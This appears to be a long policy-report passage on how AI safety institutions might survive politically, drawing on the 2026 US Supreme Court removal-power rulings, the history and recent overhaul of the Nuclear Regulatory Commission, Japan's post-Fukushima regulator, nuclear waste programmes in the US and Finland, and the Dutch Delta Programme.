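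The accountability argument works best for failures that voters can see. If a president's appointees stopped an agency from tracking a harm that takes twenty years to develop, voters would have nothing to punish until long after that president had left office, and they might never connect the harm with the decision. Control by an elected president therefore gives voters less power over slow-moving risks than it seems to.

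In her dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for ninety years when it designed dozens of agencies, including the one that regulates nuclear power. She warned that without removal protection, the other safeguards may become ineffective. A president can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, end a fixed term early, and shrink a commission to a single member. The FTC already had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that nothing now stops a president from leaving the other seats empty.

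Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress could pass a bill to take the power back, but a president would probably veto it.

### What the rulings spared

The majority did not define the limits of executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. He contrasted the power to sue companies with powers to investigate and inform, which may count as such help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority also did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under an agency's head, so some questions about them remain unsettled.

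An AI safety body that only measured risks and reported them to Congress might still be able to have leaders whom the president cannot dismiss, but one that issued binding rules or fined companies almost certainly could not. Legislators who want both functions might have to create two organisations and protect only the leaders of the one that measures and reports risks.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a legislative-branch agency that advised Congress on science and technology, opened in 1972. The president had no control over its budget requests, but that did not protect it from Congress, which closed it in 1995.

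The other exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her case continued. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the governors' protection is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before dismissing her. They did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause.

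The majority based the exception on history. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Congress realised that it would have to restrain itself and let someone else create money, so it founded a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. Two centuries later, political scientists described this kind of self-restraint as credible commitment. The First and Second Banks of the United States followed the same pattern, and the majority placed the Federal Reserve in their tradition.

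The same history shows how insulation can fail. The Second Bank's independence turned President Andrew Jackson against it. In 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter, and then easily won re-election. The country had no central bank for about eighty years and went through a series of financial panics. The bank's charter was due to expire, so Jackson did not need Congress to abolish it. An expiry date makes an institution more vulnerable because its supporters must pass a law to keep it, and opponents can end it by blocking that law.

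The protection in *Cook* is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls it the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that judges may look for precedents from the country's founding when other agencies claim an exception. An AI regulator would struggle to find such a precedent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, also saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, which a later court might resolve against the Federal Reserve.

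### The protections that remain

*Slaughter* lets a president replace the people who run an agency, but not repeal the law that created it. A statute is still the most widely available protection. It keeps an agency's duties and powers in place when its leaders change, and a later president can appoint people who want to use them.

As a rough estimate from the worked example, a statutory commission's chance of lasting fifty years would fall from 69% to 26% if fixed terms and party balance stopped having any effect. That is below the 44% for a regulator with a single head. But this probably overstates the danger. Lewis did not record removal protection separately, and an agency that loses its safeguards may not behave like one that never had them. Even the old safeguards gave less protection than they seemed to. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that presidents took only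 about two years, on average, to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments.

*Slaughter* could make some agencies more durable. A president who dislikes an independent regulator but can replace its leaders with loyal ones has less reason to put political effort into abolishing it, and may find it useful. Such an agency would count as a survivor in data like Lewis's, even though its purpose changed with each election. If that happens, survival statistics from before 2026 will become a worse guide to whether American agencies still do their jobs.

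The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress can still limit what a president's appointees do. Congress could require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present for important decisions, or require more than a simple majority. It could also set procedures that an agency must follow before it acts, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees.

All of these work by slowing an agency down or stopping it. They would help against a president who wanted a safety regulator to act rashly, but not against one who wanted it to do nothing. A quorum rule could even make that easier, because a president could stop the agency's work by dismissing members and not replacing them. *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), published by the law firm DLA Piper, advises companies to prepare for such delays and for less continuity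 between administrations.

### Fees or yearly appropriations

Agencies are also better protected when their funding doesn't need yearly approval. Congress must vote most US agencies money every year, so opponents can weaken an agency by cutting its budget or failing to pass one, without repealing any law. An agency funded by fees or charges keeps receiving money by default, so its opponents have to change the law to cut off the money. The Federal Reserve has this advantage, and the majority in *Cook* mentioned that Congress doesn't control its budget as a sign of its distance from ordinary politics.

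The statistical evidence for fee funding is weaker than this reasoning suggests. The closest category in Lewis's data is agencies that fund themselves through sales, and he found almost no effect of this funding on their survival. But the estimate is so imprecise that one standard error either way ranges from roughly halving an agency's median life to doubling it. Agencies that were not subject to White House budget review lasted much longer, and some of them also raised their own money. However, that group also includes government corporations and offices of Congress, so it is impossible to tell how much of their long life was due to their income.

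Lewis also explains how relying on fees can put an agency at risk. Congress can use its yearly vote on funding to correct an agency. Without that vote, the agency can drift further from what legislators want, until abolishing it seems worth the effort.

A handful of firms train the most advanced AI models. If their fees covered most of a safety body's costs, a fall in their profits or a campaign against the fees would threaten its budget. Yearly appropriations would instead make the body depend on Congress, which may lose interest while a harm is still growing. A mix of fees and appropriations would at least prevent one hostile decision from cutting off all its funding.

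### People who would miss it

The people who benefit from an agency can protect it where legal rules are weak. Lewis describes work by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell on parliamentary systems, where a new majority can easily undo what the last one did, so governments try to make reversal unpopular. They deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and help the recipients organise. A later government could still legally end the policy, but it would risk opposition from the people who depend on it.

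This is harder for a body that watches for slow-moving AI risks. Its main benefit is preventing harm, and many of the people it protects are still children or not yet born, while the companies that bear the costs of its work know that they do. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics was in a similar position. It produced information about farming that anyone could use, but the Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' organisation, consistently opposed the bureau.

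A safety body could improve its chances of survival by producing something people need every year. Hospitals could use its tests when choosing diagnostic software, insurers could use its incident records to set prices, and unions could use its employment data in pay negotiations. These groups would then have a reason to object if the body closed, even if they didn't care about the distant future.

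## What has happened to nuclear safety regulators?

Nuclear regulators have a much longer record than AI safety bodies, and governments have rebuilt several of them after failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, has almost every kind of insulation associated with a long life in Lewis's data. Congress created it by statute, gave its five commissioners fixed, staggered terms and allowed no more than three of them to come from one party. By the calculation in the previous section, a body with that design has a median life of 98 years. The NRC is now nearly 52 years old. The law that created it is still in force and it keeps all its powers on paper, but the White House has gained a large say over its rules since 2025.

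### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because an earlier agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had two conflicting jobs. From 1954 the AEC both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how these jobs conflicted in the case of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's chair told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not finished its review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, had found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway. Years later a cooling fault melted 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

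During the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction licence rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted quicker decisions, critics wanted stricter rules, and members of Congress came to doubt that one agency could satisfy both. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved the promotional work to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy, and safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The act also gave the NRC's commissioners the same protection from removal as members of the Federal Trade Commission.

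### Three Mile Island and the swings that followed

On 28 March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, which included both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. The commission criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety, and still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in important offices four years after the NRC took over regulation from the AEC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits, even though Congress had changed the agency's legal duties.

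Until the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had tried to regulate "power plants not people", and avoided questioning how companies ran their reactors. Afterwards it tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and stationed two resident inspectors at every plant. It also opened an office to collect and review data from operating plants. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open in a similar way at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the operators at Three Mile Island had never received a clear warning. The utilities also founded their own inspection body.

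The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. New plants also took longer to license. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence six years after its construction permit, and the second received its licence after thirteen years. The NRC was not the only cause of such delays, since construction costs were already rising sharply and orders for new reactors had already slowed before the Three Mile Island accident.

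By the 1990s the NRC had critics who thought it too heavy-handed and others who thought it too lenient. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. In 1997 government auditors complained that the agency tolerated declining safety at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach.

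Since 1990 the NRC had collected at least 90% of its budget in fees, mostly from the companies it regulated. The fees did not protect it from the threat, because Congress still voted on how much it could spend. Fees protect a regulator only if it can keep and spend them without yearly approval.

The NRC responded with the Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000 after two years of consultation and trials at eight reactors. Inspectors grade each problem by how much it matters for safety, and the NRC intervenes more for more serious problems. The industry welcomed the new process, and so did a former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry. Political pressure improved the regulator in this case, although the threat came from a senator who sympathised with the companies' complaints.

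### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The latest changes began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which both parties supported. It lowered fees for developers of new reactor designs, made it easier for the NRC to hire, and required a new mission statement. The statement, which the NRC adopted in January 2025, commits it to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology.

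In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to submit their significant rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that the NRC can now publish a draft rule only once it and the White House office agree on the text. If they can't agree, the president decides. Previously the NRC often circulated early drafts and revised them before making a formal proposal. The review has also slowed some of the reforms the administration wants. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it was still under White House review in February 2026.

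On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks. He told the agency to revise its regulations and guidance within 18 months, meet fixed licensing deadlines, reorganise itself and cut staff outside reactor licensing. He also assigned it a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, the office that was cutting the federal workforce.

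Three weeks later, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump had first nominated in 2020, had spoken out against the workforce cuts. He called his dismissal illegal, but a year later the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* made that claim much harder to defend. The chair's term expired at the end of June. The two departures left the NRC with three commissioners, no chair and a rush of applications on the way, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025).

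The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the year after Trump took office. About a third of those who left accepted government-wide buyouts, and the agency fired some of the others, including its most senior manager. The general counsel resigned, and a lawyer who had just been acting general counsel at the Department of Energy took over the post. According to two of Camacho's sources, the new general counsel and the new senior manager sit on a steering committee with Seth Cohen, a legal adviser at the Department of Energy. The committee recommends changes to the agency and proposes regulatory reforms.

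The department promotes nuclear power and also approves test reactors itself. In September 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that Cohen had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had approved. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies do their safety reviews at the same time.

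The NRC's January 2026 guidance is closer to the second version. Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026) explains that NRC staff may observe the other departments' reviews if the developer asks them to, but should only ask questions. In October the NRC issued a rule that lets developers use data from those departments' test reactors in commercial applications. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), applicants must still prove they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

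Trump made Ho Nieh chair of the NRC in January 2026. By then the commission again had five members, three of them Republicans. On 4 February the NRC (2026) announced that it would combine licensing and inspection within three divisions, for new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste. It completed the reorganisation in June. Inspectors may now learn about a plant earlier, but they could also come under managers whose main concern is meeting licensing deadlines. Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had warned in 1979 about giving priority to licensing.

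### What the new rules change

The NRC planned 27 sets of rule changes under the order. By August 2026 it had finished 7 and proposed 15 more, according to *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026). The White House wanted the whole revision finished by the end of the year, but the work is running late.

The proposal most relevant to slow harm would change the rules on radiation doses. Since 1972, before the NRC existed, American regulators have required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. This requirement is based on the assumption that any dose adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping that assumption but replacing the open-ended duty with set steps for managing doses below the limits.

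Opponents of the present rule argue that plants spend heavily to prevent harm that nobody can detect. The NRC said in 2021 that it is "generally impossible" to tell whether very low doses increase disease. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Joe Biden, wants long-term studies of exposed people before the rule changes. If the new rule is a mistake, any additional cancers may take decades to appear and be too few to distinguish from cancers with other causes.

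Another proposal would reduce the number of non-emergency events that plants must report. It would also relax control-room staffing rules and modify earthquake requirements (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*). Fewer reports would save work, and many of those dropped may be trivial, but a regulator can notice that a fault is becoming more common only if plants report it while it is still minor, as Davis-Besse showed.

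In November the NRC narrowed the work of the expert committee that had objected to Fermi 1. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that under the new rule the committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other issues that matter for safety. The committee will no longer have to review licence renewals, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The public can comment on the rule until 17 December.

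The case for this change is reasonable, because the expert committee spent much of its time on familiar designs. Congress was considering a similar change. In July House Democrats objected to a bill that would limit the expert committee's reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). In September a House committee unanimously approved an amended version that would let the experts themselves decide whether an application raised anything new. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that the House committee's senior Democrat had made the amendments a condition of his support. But an ageing plant's problems would also come up in routine licence renewals, so a panel that looks mainly for novelty could miss gradual deterioration.

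Public comments still have some influence, though it may not last. In January 2026 the NRC dropped a plan to phase out its requirement that new reactors withstand the impact of a large airliner, after receiving what it called significant and adverse comments. By May its list of finished rules included conditional expiry dates for aircraft-impact requirements, which it now described as "duplicative and outdated".

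### The case for the overhaul and the case against it

Reformers see the NRC as the main obstacle to building reactors. Ted Nordhaus, who heads the Breakthrough Institute, testified to a House committee that no other nuclear initiative could succeed unless the government fixed the agency. Slow licensing does harm if it keeps coal and gas plants running, and small companies can run out of money while waiting for a license.

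The NRC has become faster. It finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. For the first anniversary of the order, it listed results that included its quickest licence renewal, which took under 12 months (NRC, 2026). Later that year it issued its third construction permit of 2026 for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026).

These results measure speed, and only years of operation will show whether the reactors are as safe as slower reviews would have made them. The order also doesn't account for all of the increase in speed. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that campaigns for quicker licensing, told Camacho that the NRC was already speeding up before Trump returned to office. And licensing may not have been what held the industry back. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap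 gas and a lack of finance, and calls the overhaul an experiment in whether regulation was the problem. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour reform, also attribute the failure of the last planned expansion, in the 2000s, largely to falling gas prices and the Fukushima accident.

The critics' main concern is who controls the regulator. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Barack Obama, said an agency in this position is not independent. If the critics are right, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974 has returned.

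The evidence for this is substantial but incomplete. The officials spoke anonymously, the commissioners still vote on rules and licences, and two Energy Department officials said the government-efficiency representative had not told them how to vote on specific items. Nieh rejects the charge, and told a conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). A regulator can also listen to the government's energy plans without lowering its standards.

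But Lyman points out that outsiders can no longer tell how much political influence there is, because the NRC and the White House settle each draft before anyone else sees it. This objection is stronger than one about any single disputed meeting, because a promoter of nuclear power now helps plan the regulator's reforms and the public has lost one of its main ways of checking the result.

Many supporters of nuclear power share this concern. Third Way's *NRC Reform the Right Way* argues that undermining the agency could damage public trust in the industry. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Making Nuclear Regulatory Reform Durable* argues that investors need rules that last for decades and may hesitate if each new administration rewrites them.

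Relations between the NRC and the industry have changed. In 1989 the agency's senior manager told companies, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." In 2026 Rita Baranwal of the reactor developer Radiant said that working with the NRC "feels like a partnership". That could mean that officials and engineers are solving problems together, or that officials have stopped asking awkward questions. The only way to tell is to examine the quality of the NRC's decisions.

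In a September 2026 letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for ten years of data on workers' radiation doses as a baseline, the objections that NRC staff had filed, and the measures the agency would use to track safety. They also asked what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed. Congress could use the answers to check whether the NRC was still doing its job before an accident happened.

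### Japan before and after Fukushima

From 2001 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The US Congress had separated regulation from promotion in 1974. Officials rotated between the Japanese agency and the rest of the ministry, so few of them knew the plants as well as the utilities did. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and checked the agency's work, but it could not give orders to the utilities.

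On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission of inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company.

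The company and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency also knew that the company had not prepared for this, but did not order it to act. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told utilities that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

The inquiry described this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had ordered measures to help plants cope with severe damage. The inquiry found that Japanese officials had learned of these measures but had not passed them on to the company. It thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

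In September 2012 the government replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Diet's consent, and they hold their regular meetings in public. The law restricts its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. It also lets the authority apply new standards to old reactors, which its predecessor could not do.

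The authority has used its powers. It issued stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures in 2013, and utilities had restarted only 14 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors by the end of 2024. Lawsuits, local opposition and the cost of upgrading old plants are part of the reason so few had restarted. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

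But the authority's independence has already come under pressure. After the accident, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. In 2023 the government decided not to count time that reactors had spent shut down toward the limit, so some could run for more than 60 years after they first started. The authority's commissioners approved new safety rules for older reactors by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change. The Diet then moved the limit on operating life into a law that the industry ministry administers.

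The authority still inspects ageing reactors and can refuse to let them run. But eleven years after the separation, the ministry that promotes nuclear power regained control of one decision about how long reactors may operate. Despite the better design, public confidence in Japan's regulator and nuclear industry has not fully recovered from its collapse after Fukushima, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

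### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern international rivalry or propose a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group, on domestic safety regulation, is fairly optimistic. Its recommendations include a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise, oversight from development through to use, and systems for reporting incidents. Some of these works also call for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below set thresholds.

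Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because past failures show what to avoid. The AEC and Japan's old regulator failed because the people promoting nuclear power also oversaw its safety, officials depended on companies for knowledge, and nobody had to act on a warning. These problems had little to do with the physics of reactors, and all three could occur in an AI agency. The dependence on companies could be worse, since private firms have led the development of advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning.

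Methods of regulation transfer less easily to AI. Affirmative safety works for reactors partly because inspectors can measure radiation in units that everyone accepts. AI has no agreed physical measure of danger, so two experts may accept a model's test score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Experts also dispute the effects of low doses of radiation, but they agree on how to measure the dose.

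AI also has many more uses than nuclear power. A power reactor stays in one place and does one main job, so the NRC can station inspectors at the plant. A single AI model can advise a doctor, write a political advertisement and screen job applicants. Much of the gradual harm that researchers fear would come from how millions of people use such systems, and an inspector at the company that trained the model would not see it.

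AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. Congress ordered a new licensing route for advanced reactors in a law that took effect in January 2019, and the NRC finished the rule in March 2026. In seven years, AI companies would replace their models many times. This is a serious problem for an agency that licenses individual models, but a smaller one for an agency that tracks effects on people, such as changes in doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided, because it can keep taking the same measurement whichever model a hospital uses.

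Finally, Hatz's sources point out that governments agreed about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the risks of AI. Visible disasters also led to many of the reforms in civilian nuclear power. The NRC strengthened its inspections after Three Mile Island, and Japan created an independent regulator after Fukushima, although there had been warnings before both accidents. A slow-moving AI risk may never produce such an event, so the agency monitoring it would need legislators to decide in advance how bad a trend must become before someone has to act.

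## How do century-long programmes keep their money and their knowledge?

Some countries have worked steadily on nuclear waste for more than forty years, even though it rarely causes accidents that force a government to act. Spent fuel, the used uranium from a reactor, stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The usual plan is to bury it in a repository, a network of tunnels deep in stable rock. Choosing a site, filling the tunnels and sealing them can take more than a century.

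In 1982 the US Congress set up a programme to dispose of spent nuclear fuel, and in 1983 Finland's government adopted a timetable for doing the same. Finland now has a licensed repository, while the United States has $51 billion in a fund, no repository, and almost 100,000 tonnes of spent fuel at its reactor sites.

### Yucca Mountain and the American waste fund

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent nuclear fuel and made the utilities pay for it. They paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund and passed the cost on to their customers. In return, the Department of Energy signed contracts promising to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998.

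The act required the government to propose two sites. In 1987 Congress changed the law so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, as the act allowed, but Congress overrode the veto, which the act also allowed.

Nevada's politicians then fought the project through the budget, with more success. Congress has given Yucca Mountain no money since 2010, the year the department disbanded its waste office. The first Trump administration asked for funds three years in a row, and Congress refused each time (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In August 2026 Yucca Mountain was still the only site the law authorised (Congressional Research Service, 2026), though the department had invited states to volunteer to host new ones.

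The law reserves the waste fund for one purpose. This did not help, because the department can spend the money only if Congress votes to release it. Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* that Congress applies the same rules to the fund as to ordinary tax revenue, so waste disposal has to compete with everything else the government funds.

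The fund still earned $1.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly interest on government bonds, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Congress released about $12 million of it, less than 1% of the year's earnings. In its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department requests the same amount again to guard and maintain the unused site and oversee the fund. The fund has proved durable, lasting more than forty years and still growing, but it has almost stopped serving its purpose.

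### The price of a broken promise

When 1998 passed without a repository, the utilities sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. The government pays these damages from the Judgment Fund, a standing account for court judgments that needs no yearly vote. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts the year's payments at $1.12 billion, more than ninety times what Congress released from the waste fund. The table combines figures from this report with congressional testimony by Cawley (2009) and Cawley (2015).

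| Date | Damages already paid | Estimated total, including future payments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | $0.6 billion | over $12 billion |
| December 2015 | $5.3 billion | $29 billion |
| September 2025 | $12.2 billion | $51 billion to $56 billion |

Inflation explains only part of the increase. Each estimate assumed that the department would soon start taking fuel, and each time it didn't. Barrett and colleagues expect the latest estimate to be too low for the same reason.

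A penalty protects a long-term commitment only if it falls on the people who decide whether to keep it. Breaking the promise has cost taxpayers billions, but hardly any of that cost fell on the people who could have kept it. The damages came out of a separate account, so a member of Congress could please Nevada by voting against money for Yucca Mountain without reducing the money for any other programme.

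The department has since weakened its promise for new reactors. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, found that the revised contract gives the government until ten years after a reactor's licence expires to remove its fuel. A typical reactor has a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so the government has about 70 years from start-up to remove the fuel. If it misses that deadline, the contract caps damages at $5 million a year in 2008 dollars, and the government may owe nothing if the delay happened because Congress failed to act. The department began using these terms about 17 years ago and seems never to have explained them publicly. They protect taxpayers from another round of lawsuits, but they also remove most of the pressure to find a site.

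### Finland's repository

Finland's 1983 timetable for nuclear waste called for choosing a site by 2000 and starting disposal around 2020. Geologists surveyed the whole country and narrowed the candidates to four. A 1987 law gave the local council a veto that no higher authority could override. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant on the island of Olkiluoto, voted in favour by 20 to 7 in 2000. Parliament ratified the choice in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

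Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear operators, started digging in 2004, at first to study the rock. It received a construction licence in 2015. The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a spent-fuel repository. At each stage officials had to decide a limited question with the evidence they had, and a bad decision would not yet have committed them to burying any fuel.

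Posiva had asked for a licence starting in March 2024, but the regulator, STUK, did not finish its review until the summer of 2026. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Working on the project for so long gave STUK the expertise to challenge Posiva.

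Posiva drilled the first hole for a waste canister in August, but it has not buried any fuel. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK must inspect the plant first and that Posiva has given no starting date. Disposal should continue into the 2120s, when the company will seal the tunnels and the state will take over responsibility for them. The licence expires at the end of 2070, so a later government will have to decide whether disposal continues. Posiva must also submit a new safety assessment within ten years.

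The funding works differently from the American system, in which utilities handed both the money and the responsibility for the waste to a department that gained nothing by finishing the work. Here the operators remain responsible for their waste until the repository closes. Each year the authorities estimate the cost of dealing with all the waste produced so far, and the operators must keep that much in a fund outside the state budget. The operators pay for the work themselves as it proceeds. As the remaining cost falls, the fund returns the difference to them, which gives them a financial reason to finish.

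The operators can borrow back part of the Finnish fund's money against security. If an operator went bankrupt and its security lost value, the state could face a shortfall.

### What a designer can copy from Finland

Some of Finland's success came from its circumstances. The repository serves only five reactors, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). It has room for 6,500 tonnes of uranium, a small fraction of the American total, which is spread across more than 76 sites. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) gives the bedrock's age as 1.9 billion years. Eurajoki's residents had lived beside reactors for two decades, and the reactors brought in tax revenue. Posiva's chief executive also credited the stability of Finnish society.

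Other countries' experience suggests that design mattered too. Canada is a large federation, so its politics resemble America's more than Finland's. After an official review in 1998, its parliament required the reactor owners to set up an independent non-profit organisation to handle the waste. That organisation looked for a community willing to host a repository and chose a site in 2024. Sweden has started building its repository, also through a company that the reactor owners control.

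Barrett and colleagues therefore want Congress to charter a similar corporation and give it control of its own finances. The operators may not need to own it, since France has made good progress with a state agency. The need for local consent is the stronger lesson. Congress could overrule Nevada's governor but could not make later legislators pay for a project that Nevada's senators opposed. The programme might have lost its preferred site to a veto in 1987, but it would then have had decades to find another.

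An AI safety body could copy the staged decisions and keep its money outside the yearly budget, but Finland's method of setting contributions would be much harder to copy. Engineers can weigh spent fuel and estimate the cost of burying it, but nobody can calculate what a company owes for its share of a gradual loss of human skills or influence. An AI company may also disappear long before the harm is clear, so a government would have to collect the money early, at a rate that will be partly arbitrary.

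### The Dutch Delta Programme

Dutch flood protection has no end date and is funded through the ordinary budget. A flood from the sea killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, and the government spent the next four decades building dams and storm barriers. In 2008 a government committee warned that these would not be enough as the sea rose. Parliament responded with the Delta Act, which took effect in 2012, although there had been no disaster on the scale of 1953 since.

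The act has three main parts. The government appoints a Delta Commissioner to coordinate the work of ministries, provinces, municipalities and regional water boards. Every year the commissioner proposes a Delta Programme, which sets out the planned work and its progress, and the government sends it to parliament in September with the national budget. The Delta Fund provides well over €1 billion a year for the work, and its budget shows planned spending more than a decade ahead.

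The commissioner, the plan and the fund each make up for a weakness in the others. The commissioner can't give ministers orders, but can tell parliament every year that the work is late. The fund makes the plan harder to ignore, and the plan gives the money a purpose, so it is less likely to pile up unused the way the American fund has. Parliament still votes on the Delta Fund and could cut it. But unspent money carries over to the next year, and because the budget is tied to particular projects, a cut would delay dikes that people are waiting for.

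The law also makes it possible to check whether the programme is working. By 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Engineers must regularly test the dikes against standards based on this target, and the government reviews its main strategic decisions every six years. These checks would make a missed target hard to hide, even if the programme survived.

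Dutch circumstances also help. More than half of the country could flood, so most voters live with the risk. The water boards, the oldest of which date from the 13th century, raise their own taxes and share the cost of strengthening the main dikes with the national government. The Delta Act is only fourteen years old and no government has yet tried to dismantle it, so it is better evidence that a democracy can plan for a slow danger than that the arrangement will last a century.

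### Records for people who don't know they need them

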